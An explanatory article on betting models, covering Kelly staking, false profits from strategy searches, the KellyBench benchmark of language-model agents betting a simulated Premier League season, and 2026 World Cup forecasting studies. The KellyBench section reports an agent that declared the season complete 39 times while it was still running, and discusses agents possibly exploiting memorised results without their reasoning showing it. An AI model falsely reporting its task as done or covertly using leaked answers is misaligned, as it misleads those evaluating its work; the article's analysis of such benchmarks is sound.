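A bettor with an advantage still has to decide how much to stake. Betting the whole bankroll each time gives the highest average profit but almost certain ruin. The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run.

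Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of the bankroll at decimal odds o on an outcome with probability p. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f(o − 1), and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because these factors multiply from one bet to the next, long-run growth depends on their average logarithm:

G = p × ln(1 + f(o − 1)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

G is highest where its slope is zero, which is where

p(o − 1) / (1 + f(o − 1)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

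Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (po − 1) / (o − 1)

The top of the fraction is the expected profit per pound staked, and the bottom is the profit per pound if the bet wins. If the expected profit is zero or negative, the bettor should not bet.

With a 55% chance at odds of 2.00, the stake is 0.10 / 1.00, or 10% of the bankroll. The next table shows the results when the real chance is 55%, including cases where the bettor overestimates it.

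| Bettor's estimate | Full Kelly stake | Growth per bet | Half the Kelly stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | +0.50% | 5% | +0.38% |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | 10% | +0.50% |
| 65% | 30% | −1.61% | 15% | +0.37% |

An error of five percentage points removes all the growth. With an error of ten points, a typical bankroll shrinks by about 80% over 100 bets, even though every bet has a positive expected profit, because large losses are hard to recover from. A bettor who loses 30% of the bankroll needs a gain of 43% to get back to the start. Benter warned that the bankroll will shrink if the bettor overestimates the advantage by more than a factor of two. This matches the table, where the real advantage is 10% and growth disappears when the bettor thinks it is 20%.

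Many bettors therefore stake only a half or a third of the Kelly amount. Staking half reduces growth by a quarter when the estimate is right and prevents most of the damage when it is wrong. It also makes the bankroll less volatile. In the standard approximation for many small bets with correct probabilities, the bankroll has a 50% chance of falling to half its starting value at some point with full Kelly stakes, and a 12.5% chance with half Kelly stakes. Benter used fractional stakes throughout. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Matej and colleagues which found that a method that adjusts the fraction worked well in horse racing, basketball and football.

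Staking also determines whether profit is a good measure of a forecast. In a market without a margin, the growth of a bankroll spread across the outcomes by the Kelly rule equals the bookmaker's log loss minus the bettor's. A full Kelly bettor therefore needs better probabilities than the bookmaker, as Hubáček points out. Model B in the earlier example made 5% with equal stakes. Under the Kelly formula, it would stake 42% of the bankroll on the home team, when the right stake is under 7%, and the bankroll would shrink by about 5% per bet. With equal stakes, profit depends mainly on whether the model picks outcomes whose odds are too high, and hardly at all on how accurate its probabilities are.

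### Walsh and Joshi: choosing a model by calibration

The risk of overbetting is a good reason to prefer calibrated models. In a review of *Accuracy Without Profit*, a study of Premier League betting, Ashraf (2026) notes that the most accurate model was right 52.83% of the time but lost the most money, $11,049. The study's models bet as if they would win 60% of the time, but they won 49%.

Walsh and Joshi trained models on several NBA seasons and simulated bets on another. The average return was +34.69% when they selected models by calibration and −35.17% when they selected by accuracy. Galekwa and colleagues describe this as "69.86% higher average returns". That figure is the difference between the two returns in percentage points, but a reader could take it to mean a profit about 1.7 times as large.

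The significance of the 34.69% profit depends on how Walsh and Joshi measured the return. If it is a share of the money staked, it is about ten times what Kaunitz and colleagues made at closing odds. A bettor would need to win about 71% of bets at typical odds of 1.91 to achieve it, which is hard to believe for the NBA. If it is growth of the starting bankroll, it is far less remarkable, because 1,000 bets of 1% of that bankroll, at an average profit of 3.5% of the stake, would produce about the same growth. Walsh and Joshi published a corrigendum in March 2025, and anyone relying on the figures should use the corrected version.

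One season is also a short test of a general rule for choosing models. Calibration alone cannot make a model profitable. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives every home team the same 55% chance of winning. If a bookmaker offers odds of 5.00 on a very weak home team, the model's estimate implies an expected return of £2.75 for each £1 staked, and the Kelly formula would stake 44% of the bankroll on a team that will probably lose. Calibration helps to size bets when the model's predictions already contain information that the odds don't reflect.

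### How a search creates false profits

A developer with ten seasons of data can test hundreds of strategies in an afternoon, such as betting only on away teams, only in spring, or only at odds above 3.00. Some will show a profit by chance, even if none has any advantage.

A £1 bet at even money with no edge is equally likely to win or lose £1, so its result has a standard deviation of £1. Over 1,000 such bets, the return has a standard error of 1 / √1,000, or about 3.2%. A single strategy will rarely make more than 6% by luck. But if a developer tests 100 independent strategies with no edge and keeps the best, its return will average about 8%, or 2.5 standard errors above zero.

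| Strategies tried | Best return by luck, on average | Return needed to pass a corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 12.3% |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, each has to be significant at the 0.05% level. Luck would produce a return of 7.9% or more about once in 160 attempts, so that return looks convincing if a reader hears about only one strategy. If the developer tried 100, there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one would do that well by luck.

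The strategies in a search are rarely independent. Betting at thresholds of 5% and 6% selects many of the same matches, so the results are correlated and the Bonferroni correction is too strict. A simulation can account for this overlap. The developer replaces the actual match results with random ones drawn from the bookmaker's margin-free probabilities, reruns the entire search, and records the best profit. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the search would produce a profit as large as the actual one if no strategy had an edge. This works only if the simulation covers every strategy the developer tried, even those abandoned early on.

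Luck affects betting returns more at longer odds. At fair decimal odds of o, the profit on a £1 bet has a standard deviation of £√(o − 1), so the average return on 1,000 bets at 16.00 has a standard error of about 12%. A backtest of bets at those odds needs about 15 times as many bets as one at even money to be equally precise.

The simplest protection is to keep the final season out of the search and use it as test data, but one season is often too short. A real advantage of 3% would be less than one standard error above zero after 1,000 even-money bets, and reaching two standard errors would take about 4,400 bets.

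Searching for the best threshold cannot explain the simulated profits of Kaunitz and colleagues. They report trying a limited range of thresholds, and their 3.5% profit on 56,435 bets is about seven standard errors above zero. Their return was higher in the following six months, with the same threshold. If those profits are misleading, the cause is more likely to be the odds used to calculate them.

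### Odds that nobody could have taken

A system that selects the highest odds on the market will also select bookmakers' mistakes and errors in the dataset. *Betting on a buzz* (Ramirez, Reade and Singleton, 2023) reported profits from a tennis strategy that used data from players' Wikipedia pages. A reanalysis found that a single bet, wrongly recorded at odds that were far too high, had a large effect on the results. Once the data were corrected, the strategy no longer made money in any realistic betting scenario. It still made a theoretical profit at the best odds on the market, mostly because individual bookmakers' odds were outliers.

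When Kaunitz and colleagues checked bookmakers' websites, about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed. Their simulation was still profitable after they removed a random 30% of the bets. But the missing odds were probably not a random sample, because bookmakers have most reason to correct their most generous prices quickly. If the odds that disappeared would have returned 26% and the others 3%, the backtest would show a profit of 9.9%, but a real bettor would make 3%. Removing bets at random would not reveal this difference. The paper bets are better evidence because they include only odds that were still available, but there were only 407 of them.

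Closing odds have a similar problem, because a bettor cannot know which odds will be the last until bookmakers stop taking bets shortly before the match. Kaunitz and colleagues therefore repeated their test with odds from at least an hour before kick-off.

### Limits on winning accounts and prices that adapt

A few months after Kaunitz and colleagues started betting money, bookmakers began to refuse their bets or limit the stakes, in one case to $1.25. Their real bets had made an average profit of $3.61 each. At the same rate of return, a $1.25 bet would make nine cents, too little to justify placing it. Kaunitz and colleagues ended the experiment, noting that the limits were unlikely to affect bets at random and could have reduced their returns.

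They concluded that bookmakers rig the market against successful customers, and called for governments to make bookmakers either stop the practice or admit to it. The limits are also some indirect evidence for the system. The profit came from so few bets that it could easily have been luck, so the bookmakers may have reacted to the bets themselves, which repeatedly took odds well above those other bookmakers offered. That would suggest that the bookmakers also expected such bets to win in the long run, though it doesn't mean anyone else could make the same profit.

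Benter did not face this problem in the same form, because a pool pays winners with other bettors' money and the track takes its share whoever wins. Instead, his own bets reduced the odds. Suppose bettors have put $1 million into a pool, with 5% of it on a horse that has a 7% chance of winning. A very small bet returns an average of $1.13 per dollar. A $10,000 bet lowers the payout per dollar from $16.20 to $13.64 and the average return to $0.95, so the bet loses money on average. In a pool of $10 million, the same bet would still return $1.11 per dollar. Hong Kong bettors staked more than $10 million on each race, and few other racetracks could have supported a system of this size.

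A betting system can become less profitable as other bettors and bookmakers adapt. After Benter's success, more betting syndicates formed in Hong Kong, and the Jockey Club began to publish detailed data that helped ordinary bettors compete with them. Each group that bets on an undervalued horse lowers its odds for everyone else. A backtest cannot include this reaction because it uses past odds that were formed without the system's bets. Kaunitz and colleagues published their code and data, so any bookmaker can now use the same rule to find its own outlying odds and correct them before customers bet on them.

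## KellyBench: AI agents that build their own models for a Premier League season

Benter's horse-racing system took years of human work. In April 2026 the London company General Reasoning published KellyBench, which tests whether language models can build and run a betting system by themselves. The first version covered eight models, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). Grady and colleagues then dropped three that could not reliably finish the task. They ran the other five through the same simulated football season five times each, and every model lost money on average.

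### How the simulated season works

Each language model works as an agent that can run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. It starts the 2023–24 English Premier League season with £220 and a large collection of past data. Match results go back to 1993, shots and cards to 2000, and bookmakers' odds to 2002. The collection also includes player statistics from several European leagues and cups since 2008. The agent can write Python programs on a small computer without internet access.

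The season has 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent looks up the fixtures and closing odds, runs or revises its model, and bets on home wins, draws, away wins, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The agent has to place at least one bet per matchday, but a penny is enough. The simulation settles the bets and releases that day's results and player statistics, so the agent can refit its model before the next matchday.

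The odds contain a margin of 5.3%. After each matchday the agent receives a reward of

ln(bankroll after / bankroll before)

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. If an agent's bankroll falls from £220 to £110 and then recovers to £220, its rewards are −0.693 and +0.693, which sum to zero. The benchmark is named after the Kelly stake, which maximises the expected reward.

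A season takes an agent between 500 and 1,000 commands, and one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

### Returns over 25 runs

Grady and colleagues compared the agents with a Dixon–Coles goal model and with two people who each had a week to build a model. One had two years' experience modelling football, and the other was an AI researcher who had never worked on sports betting. Returns in the table are changes in the bankroll over the season. The last column shows how much worse a model's log loss was than the market's on the bets it placed.

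| Bettor | Return | Best run | Worst run | Bets | Log loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced modeller | +5.1% | – | – | 39 | – |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | – | – | 140 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | – | – | 249 | – |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
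| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. In its discussion of the human baselines, the paper claims that the Dixon–Coles model outperformed all the agents, but according to the paper's figures, the model beat three of the five.

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. Claude lost the least in the first version, which had three runs per model, according to Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*. Claude's five runs varied so much that its average return has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, over three times the gap between its average and GPT-5.4's.

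A single bet accounts for much of GPT-5.4's lead. Its best run staked 8% of the bankroll at a time and put £8.64 on one outcome of Arsenal against Aston Villa at odds of 10.0, which implies that the bankroll had fallen to about £108. The bet won, and the run finished with £295. If the bet had lost and later bets had made the same percentage gains, the run would have finished with about £158, a loss of 28%. GPT-5.4's average return would then have been about −20%, worse than Claude's or the Dixon–Coles model's.

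The log loss figures are stronger evidence that the agents had no advantage. All five models gave less accurate probabilities than the market on the bets they chose. With a log loss gap of 0.016, staking the full Kelly amount would shrink a bankroll by about 1.6% per bet, or 96% over Claude's 202 bets, even if the bookmaker took no margin. Claude lost much less because its stakes were small.

Some of the other losses had little to do with football. One Kimi agent wrote a correct function for calculating Kelly stakes but never used it, then bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton because of a garbled command. Another declared the season complete 39 times while it was still running. The benchmark tests both whether an agent can forecast football and whether it can carry out a long task, so the worst returns make the forecasts look worse than they were.

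### Profitable backtests

Most agents simulated bets on past seasons before they started, and many found a strategy that seemed to make money. For example, a GLM-5 agent found one with a return of 2.62%, which is small enough to be luck, and used it without testing it on other matches.

In seven of the 25 runs, match results leaked into the backtest or the forecasting program. One Claude agent's backtest showed a return of 9,858%. The agent had used a standard Python tool to adjust its model's probabilities to fit the results in the whole training set. It then backtested the model on matches whose results had already shaped those probabilities.

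That agent then made 21.5% in the simulated season, the best result of the Claude runs. Grady and colleagues credit its cautious stakes, which were a quarter of the Kelly amount and never more than 8% of the bankroll. Small stakes limit losses, but they cannot make a losing set of bets profitable, so the agent must also have picked well or been lucky. We can't tell which from its backtest.

Keeping training and validation matches carefully separate did not always prevent the problem. In one example from the paper, a program added features to a model one by one because each improved forecasts on the validation matches, but none improved forecasts on later matches. Grady and colleagues attribute this to changes in football, including the seasons without crowds. Overfitting to the validation matches could produce the same pattern.

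Several agents also used the bookmakers' odds as features and then looked for bets where their model's estimates differed from those odds. One Gemini agent, which lost 63.6%, trained its model only on five columns of odds. Such a model has no information beyond the odds, so most of its apparent "good bets" are model errors.

### Luton Town and the other promoted teams

Three clubs join the Premier League each year from the division below, the Championship. In 2023 they were Burnley, Sheffield United and Luton Town. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the match data contained no Premier League results for them.

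If a Dixon–Coles program gives an unknown team zero for both its attack and defence ratings, it treats the newcomer as an average Premier League side. Suppose that Luton's true ratings are −0.25 for attack and 0.20 for defence, which means that they score 22% fewer goals than an average team and concede 22% more. They are at home to an average team, and home advantage is 0.20. The two sets of ratings give these forecasts:

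| Ratings | Luton's goals | Opponents' goals | Luton win | Draw | Luton lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero by default | 1.22 | 1.00 | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| True | 0.95 | 1.22 | 29% | 29% | 42% |

A bookmaker who knows the true probabilities and adds a 5.3% margin will offer odds of about 3.31 on Luton. The model with default ratings predicts a 36% profit on that bet, and the Kelly formula would set the stake at 16% of the bankroll. On average, the bet loses 5% of the stake. The same error affects every match Luton play, so the model will keep rating losing bets as profitable all season.

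One of the Claude agents made a mistake of this kind on the opening day, when Burnley played Manchester City, the champions. Its model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8.0 implied at most 12.5%. The agent bet £17 on Burnley, a quarter of the Kelly stake, along with £6 on the draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. It lost all three bets, which together came to nearly 13% of its money.

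Bettors had other information about the promoted clubs. The Political Economy of Football V2's *Are Hatters just too sensible?* (2026) reports that Luton had the lowest wage bill in the league that season, at £57 million, followed by Sheffield United at £64 million and Burnley at £93 million. Luton also spent the least on transfers, £27 million compared with £47 million for the next lowest club, and were relegated. A forecast made in August 2023 could not use the full-year figures without leakage, but anyone could follow the summer's transfers as they happened.

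The agents could have reasonably estimated the strength of promoted clubs even without financial data. They could have identified these clubs by checking which teams in a season's fixtures were missing from the previous season's, and the match data included more than 80 earlier examples. An agent could have averaged those clubs' ratings from their first seasons, used that average as the starting rating for all three newcomers, and updated each club's rating after every match. Tsokos and colleagues had used a cruder version of this method, giving every promoted team the same assumed record.

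In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams. A GLM-5 agent noticed on the first matchday that Luton had no past matches and that its apparent advantage came from an error in the model. It added a rule to skip Luton's matches but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United. Some Claude agents noted that their forecasts for these clubs were implausible but followed them anyway because they had committed to using the model.

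A GPT-5.4 agent did better by letting its forecasting model ignore the names of unfamiliar teams. The model also used bookmakers' odds, so its forecasts for those teams relied mainly on the odds. This gives sensible probabilities but cannot identify good bets on promoted teams.

### Models fitted once in August

The agents received new results after every matchday, but many did not use them to refit their models. The paper is inconsistent about how many. Its table of failures lists seven runs that never refitted, while the text says the majority never updated their models.

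A model that needs current ratings but hasn't been updated since August lacks much of the relevant data by the last week of the season. With a half-life of 347 days, as in the Serie A study, that season's matches should carry about half of the total weight. A model that takes regularly updated ratings as inputs can still work with older coefficients, because the ratings already reflect the new results. Freezing the team statistics as well is much riskier. One Kimi agent used clubs' cumulative records from 1993 to 2023 and calculated an expected profit of 233% on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league, because the club had won more often in earlier periods.

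Runs that adapted fully to new results lost 11.1% on average, those that adapted partly lost 49.6%, and those that did not adapt lost 70.0%. These averages cannot isolate the effect of refitting, because GPT-5.4 and Claude did most of the adapting and also managed their money better. Among the Gemini agents, the only one that refitted its model made 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. But that is a single agent, and it also placed small bets.

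Sometimes the most useful change was to rely less on the model. The Claude agent that had bet on Burnley concluded that its forecasts depended too heavily on how often home teams win. It switched to a Poisson goal model and adjusted the forecasts towards the bookmakers' odds, much as Benter had combined a racing model with the public's odds. Its bankroll recovered from £135 to £219. A GPT-5.4 agent found that its model had a log loss of 0.974, compared with 0.971 for the market, and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. Betting as little as possible was sensible because the model's forecasts were slightly worse than the market's.

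### The experienced modeller's 260 features

The experienced modeller designed about 260 features and kept fewer than 10. Several of the rejected features had worked well for a few seasons but failed in the final backtest. The modeller spent much of the week on the backtest, choosing how to divide the seasons, how strong the evidence for a feature had to be, and how to correct for testing so many features.

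At the usual 5% significance level, about 13 of 260 worthless features would pass the test by luck. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.02% for each feature. Strict tests also reject some useful features, especially those with small effects, which helps explain why the modeller found only 39 bets worth making in a season of 380 matches.

The 5.1% profit is still weak evidence of an advantage. Even if the modeller's own probabilities were correct, a set of 39 bets like these would lose money 38% of the time. The modeller also worked on a season that had already ended and may have remembered parts of it.

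Grady and colleagues wanted a measure that depended less on luck, so they wrote a 52-point marking scheme with help from people who had worked at professional betting funds. It gives points for methods such as staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, treating promoted teams separately and correcting for false discoveries. The experienced modeller scored 73.1%, while the highest-scoring agent, Claude, averaged 26.5%. Runs with higher scores tended to lose less, partly because the scheme rewards cautious staking and cautious bettors seldom go bankrupt.

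In a further experiment, three Claude agents saw the marking scheme before they started. Their average score rose to 55.0%, and they lost 0.7% on average. This return was about ten percentage points better than Claude's earlier one, but luck could easily account for the difference in so few runs. Smaller bets could also have produced it without better forecasts. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers instead had no such effect. The agents did not read them all thoroughly, and mainly changed by using Dixon–Coles models more often.

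### What the agents may have remembered

All five models' training data runs past the end of the 2023–24 season, so the models had probably seen the results. Blocking the internet does not prevent this contamination. Grady and colleagues told the agents to bet by fixed rules instead of intuition, and warned that they would otherwise lose their whole bankroll.

A GPT-5.4 agent confirmed this concern when, before the opening match, it wrote in its reasoning that Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, which suggested betting on an away win and more than 2.5 goals. But it added that it had to base its decisions on a reliable model, and it followed the model's recommendation.

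Grady and colleagues give three main reasons for thinking that such memories did not help. The agents lost money, their methods were crude, and they did not keep changing their rules in ways that happened to fit the upcoming results.

The losses are good evidence that agents did not make much use of remembered scores. Anyone who knew the result of the opening match could have staked £220 on more than 2.5 goals at odds of 1.67 and finished the day with £367. The Claude agent that backed Burnley, the draw and a low score lost all three bets. But the agents might have lost more without any memory of the scores. The average loss also does not rule out that the three profitable runs relied on memory, so each of them would need checking.

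Crude methods are weaker evidence because an agent needs little skill to exploit one remembered fact about a season. Grady and colleagues point out that 2023–24 averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with 2.67 in the past. If goals follow a Poisson distribution with the same average in every match, the chance of more than 2.5 goals rises from 50% to 64%. At odds based on the old average and a 5.3% margin, betting on more than 2.5 goals in every match would make a profit of about 21%. This strategy requires no modelling, although the actual profit would be smaller because the real odds would have reflected some of the increase.

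The lack of suspicious rule changes is useful evidence that the agents didn't use remembered scores from individual matches, because an agent would have to keep adjusting its rules from one matchday to the next to profit from them. But an agent could build a remembered fact about the whole season into its model just once, in August, for example as a slightly lower probability for draws. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that hiding it would take more sophisticated reasoning than the agents showed. An agent might not need to hide anything, though, because its training could make certain assumptions seem natural without its reasoning ever mentioning the season's results.

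Contamination is most likely to raise returns, so the finding that none of the models made money on average is fairly reliable. The ranking of the models is less reliable because some may have memorised more of the season's results than others. Replacing club names and dates with codes would make individual results harder to recognise, although an agent could still identify famous teams from their records.

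### One season and a difficult market

Each model's five runs cover the same matches, so they show how much an agent's choices vary but not how much its results depend on the season. A strategy that favoured high scores would have looked good in all five. Grady and colleagues simulated Claude's bankroll 50,000 times by choosing one of its runs and drawing daily results from it at random, and about a third of the simulations made a profit. These simulations also reuse 2023–24, so they cannot show how Claude would do in a season with fewer goals or stronger promoted teams.

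The Premier League is also one of the hardest betting markets to beat. The closing odds may reflect injuries and line-ups that the agents could not see, and the data did not include players' positions on the pitch. An agent could therefore do good work and still lose money. The Dixon–Coles model and the AI researcher also lost money, and the only bettor to make a profit on average placed very few bets.

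The five models date from early 2026 and newer ones have since superseded them, so their returns may badly underestimate what current agents can do. Grady and colleagues plan to introduce a live version of KellyBench once models start to perform well on the replay. Until then, a model's large profit on the 2023–24 season could come from improved forecasting or from memorized results.

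## The 2026 World Cup: forecasts recorded before the matches

The language models in KellyBench may have memorized results from the season they were betting on. That could not happen with forecasts for the 2026 men's World Cup, because researchers recorded them before the matches. The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July, with 48 teams and 104 matches. The forecasts allow a comparison of a statistical model, language models and the betting market.

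### A statistical ensemble and 100,000 simulated tournaments

Andreas Groll of TU Dortmund University and Achim Zeileis of the University of Innsbruck lead a team that forecasts major tournaments. Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets machine learning*, describes the latest version of their model. It starts with four measures of each team's strength:

- **Past results.** A Poisson goal model estimates strength from eight years of international matches, giving recent ones more weight.
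- **Bookmakers' odds.** The researchers remove the margin from 24 bookmakers' odds and average them to get each team's chance of winning the title. An easy group raises that chance without making the team any better, so they search for the strengths that would produce these chances given the actual draw.
- **Player ratings.** The researchers split each club or international match into segments, for example between substitutions, and relate the goal difference in each segment to the players on the pitch.
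- **Market values.** Users of the website Transfermarkt estimate what each player would cost.

A random forest combines these measures with others, such as Elo ratings, the number of Champions League players and the country's income per person. It trains many decision trees, each on a random sample of past matches, and averages their predictions. A chance pattern that distorts one tree's predictions is often missing from the other trees' samples, so averaging reduces overfitting.

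The team trained the forest on the 535 matches of the men's World Cups and European Championships from 2006 to 2024. The four measures make up for this small sample by condensing thousands of other matches into a few numbers that the forest uses as inputs.

For each match, the forest predicts the average number of goals for each team, and two independent Poisson distributions turn these into probabilities. Fortune (2026) gives the opening match as an example. The model predicted 1.9 goals for Mexico and 0.7 for South Africa, which meant a 65% chance of a Mexico win, 21% of a draw and 14% of a South Africa win. Mexico won 2–0.

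The researchers then simulated the whole tournament 100,000 times, following the draw and the rules and treating each penalty shootout as a coin toss. Spain won 14.5% of the simulations, England and France 12.4% each, and Germany 11.2%. With this many simulations, chance shifts Spain's figure by only about 0.1 percentage points. But more simulations cannot correct an error in a team's estimated strength, because every simulation uses the same estimate.

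### What Spain's victory says about the forecast

Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final. The ensemble had made Spain the favourite, but with only a 14.5% chance of winning the title.

Another recorded forecast, from the University of Portsmouth, made England the favourites with 15.9% and gave Spain 10.1%. Spain's victory favours the ensemble, which gave Spain 14.5%, but not decisively. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should now give the ensemble a 59% probability and the Portsmouth model 41%.

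The record at earlier tournaments is mixed. The University of Innsbruck's *2026 World Cup* (2026) reports that the researchers' favourite won the 2010 World Cup, Euro 2012 and the 2019 Women's World Cup. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (Groll, Hvattum and colleagues, 2021) gave France the best chance of winning, at 14.8%, but Italy won. The Technical University of Munich, which also took part in the 2026 forecast, lists two more favourites that did not win, Brazil at the 2022 World Cup (about 15%) and France at Euro 2024 (19.2%).

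Four correct favourites out of these seven tournaments would be remarkable for picks with a 15% to 20% chance each, but the list is incomplete and the three successes in the Innsbruck release were chosen as examples. The method has also changed since the successes of 2010 and 2012. The combination with a random forest dates from 2019, and the University of Innsbruck's *Evaluation of the 2018 FIFA World Cup forecast* (2018) describes a forecast based only on the odds of 26 bookmakers and betting exchanges.

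Groll is more interested in whether the teams that the model expects to go far do so. In 2026, four of its top eight teams (Spain, England, France and Argentina) reached the quarter-finals. The model rated Germany higher than many bookmakers did, and Brazil and Argentina lower. Germany lost to Paraguay in their first knockout match, Brazil went out one round later, and Argentina reached the final. The bookmakers' ratings therefore look better for Germany and Argentina, but three teams are far too few to judge by.

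Scoring the probabilities for all 104 matches would be a better test. Neither of the two large studies of language models' forecasts for the tournament includes the ensemble, so its match forecasts can't be ranked against those of the language models. Five classical football models, including Dixon–Coles, were considered for one of the studies but left out because their forecasts could not be reproduced and there was no way to verify when they were made.

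### LLM-SoccerArena: seven language models

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) asked seven language models for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a defeat after 90 minutes. Each model forecast all 104 matches at three times: before that stage of the tournament began, 24 hours before kick-off and two hours before. At each time it made forecasts with and without web search, and with two versions of the instructions, one asking for the most likely score first and the other for the probabilities first. That makes 104 × 7 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 8,736 forecasts, all stored with the time of the request.

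The table shows average Brier scores. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | 24 hours before, with and without search | 2 hours before, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.524 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.528 | 0.517 |
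| Mistral Large | 0.546 | 0.518 |
| Closing odds | – | 0.498 |

Schröder and colleagues compared every pair of models on the forecasts made 24 hours ahead and found no significant differences. They adjusted for the 21 comparisons with the Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's and multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20, and so on. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.055, for GPT against Mistral. The uncorrected value was about 0.003, which would have been significant in a study of only those two models.

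The models also made very similar forecasts. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, so averaging all seven improved on a typical model by only 0.005.

Web search helped more, improving the average Brier score 24 hours before kick-off from 0.535 to 0.512, a gain of 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). The gain was largest in the round of 32, at 0.061, possibly because the models without search had no access to the group-stage results. Waiting until two hours before kick-off, when line-ups are clearer, improved the forecasts with search by only another 0.002.

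Search also lets a model look up the odds. With search, the share of the models' explanations that mentioned betting markets rose by 60 percentage points, while the share mentioning recent form rose by 68 points and the share mentioning injuries or line-ups rose by 53. The experiment cannot separate the value of the news from the value of the odds. The score of 0.535 without search is better evidence of the models' own knowledge of football. That score is nearly four fifths of the way from the score for equal probabilities to the market's score.

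Before the tournament, the models also gave 28 sets of answers to questions about its outcome. Eighteen picked France as champions and five picked Spain. All 28 picked Portugal to win a group that Colombia won. In several sets, the 48 teams' chances of reaching the semi-finals did not add up to four, which is impossible because exactly four teams reach them. Chances calculated from a simulation always add up to four because every simulated tournament has four semi-finalists.

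### WC2026-Agents: similar forecasts, different bets

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, also gave four models a virtual betting account. They used the models through the companies' own apps, as an ordinary customer would. About 24 hours before each match, each model searched the web, gave its probabilities and could stake up to $100. They call the benchmark WC2026-Agents.

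| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Return | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% |

All four picked the same outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Claude had the best Brier score of the four and the worst return. It mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite more than half the time, usually because its probability for a draw or an outsider was slightly higher than the market's. In one typical case, it put a draw at 28% when the market's probability was 26%, a difference well within the error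 of the forecast.

The returns are weak evidence about betting skill. Because of luck, Grok's return has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points and Claude's roughly 14, so the 28-point gap between them is less than two standard errors of the difference. Favourites also won more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match required no forecasting and would have made $1,041, a return of 10%, about the same as Grok's.

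Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for every agent, but in their own figures Grok made a 33% return on its five such bets. Five bets are too few to support a conclusion either way.

### Two scores for the same market

LLM-SoccerArena reports a Brier score of 0.498 for the market, while WC2026-Agents reports 0.469 for the same 104 matches. This difference of 0.029 is larger than the benefit of web search.

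Schröder and colleagues used the median of the last odds before kick-off from 15 to 25 bookmakers per match, while Ding and colleagues used opening odds, mostly from one bookmaker. The opening odds have the better score here, although they should normally have the worse one.

A more likely explanation is how the studies coded knockout matches. Both say that they score the result after 90 minutes, so a match won in extra time or a shootout should count as a draw. Two matches won in extra time were the final, which was 0–0 after 90 minutes according to FIFA (2026), and Argentina's 3–2 win over Cape Verde in the round of 32.

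Ding and colleagues seem to have counted wins in extra time as ordinary wins, since they mention only shootouts as draws. They list eight knockout matches that all four agents got wrong, and describe four as shootouts and four as upsets in normal time. If Argentina's match against Cape Verde had counted as a draw, it should have been on the list as a ninth case or a different kind of case, because Argentina were clear favourites.

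The size of the gap fits this explanation. The market's favourite was right in 66 matches in LLM-SoccerArena and 71 in WC2026-Agents, a difference of five. Counting a draw as a win for the favourite lowers the Brier score for that match by

2 × (favourite's probability − draw's probability)

With probabilities of 0.55 for the favourite and 0.25 for the draw, the reduction is 0.60. Five such matches would lower the average over 104 matches by 5 × 0.60 / 104 = 0.029, which equals the gap.

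In WC2026-Agents, the market scored better in the knockout rounds (0.431) than in the groups (0.486), where lower scores are better. Ding and colleagues attribute this to mismatches in the knockout rounds. The results in LLM-SoccerArena make that explanation doubtful, because the language models' median score got worse in every round, from 0.403 in the groups to 0.663 in the semi-finals.

This evidence is strong but circumstantial. Different odds could have changed the favourite in a few even matches, and the gap will remain partly unexplained until someone compares the two studies' public data match by match.

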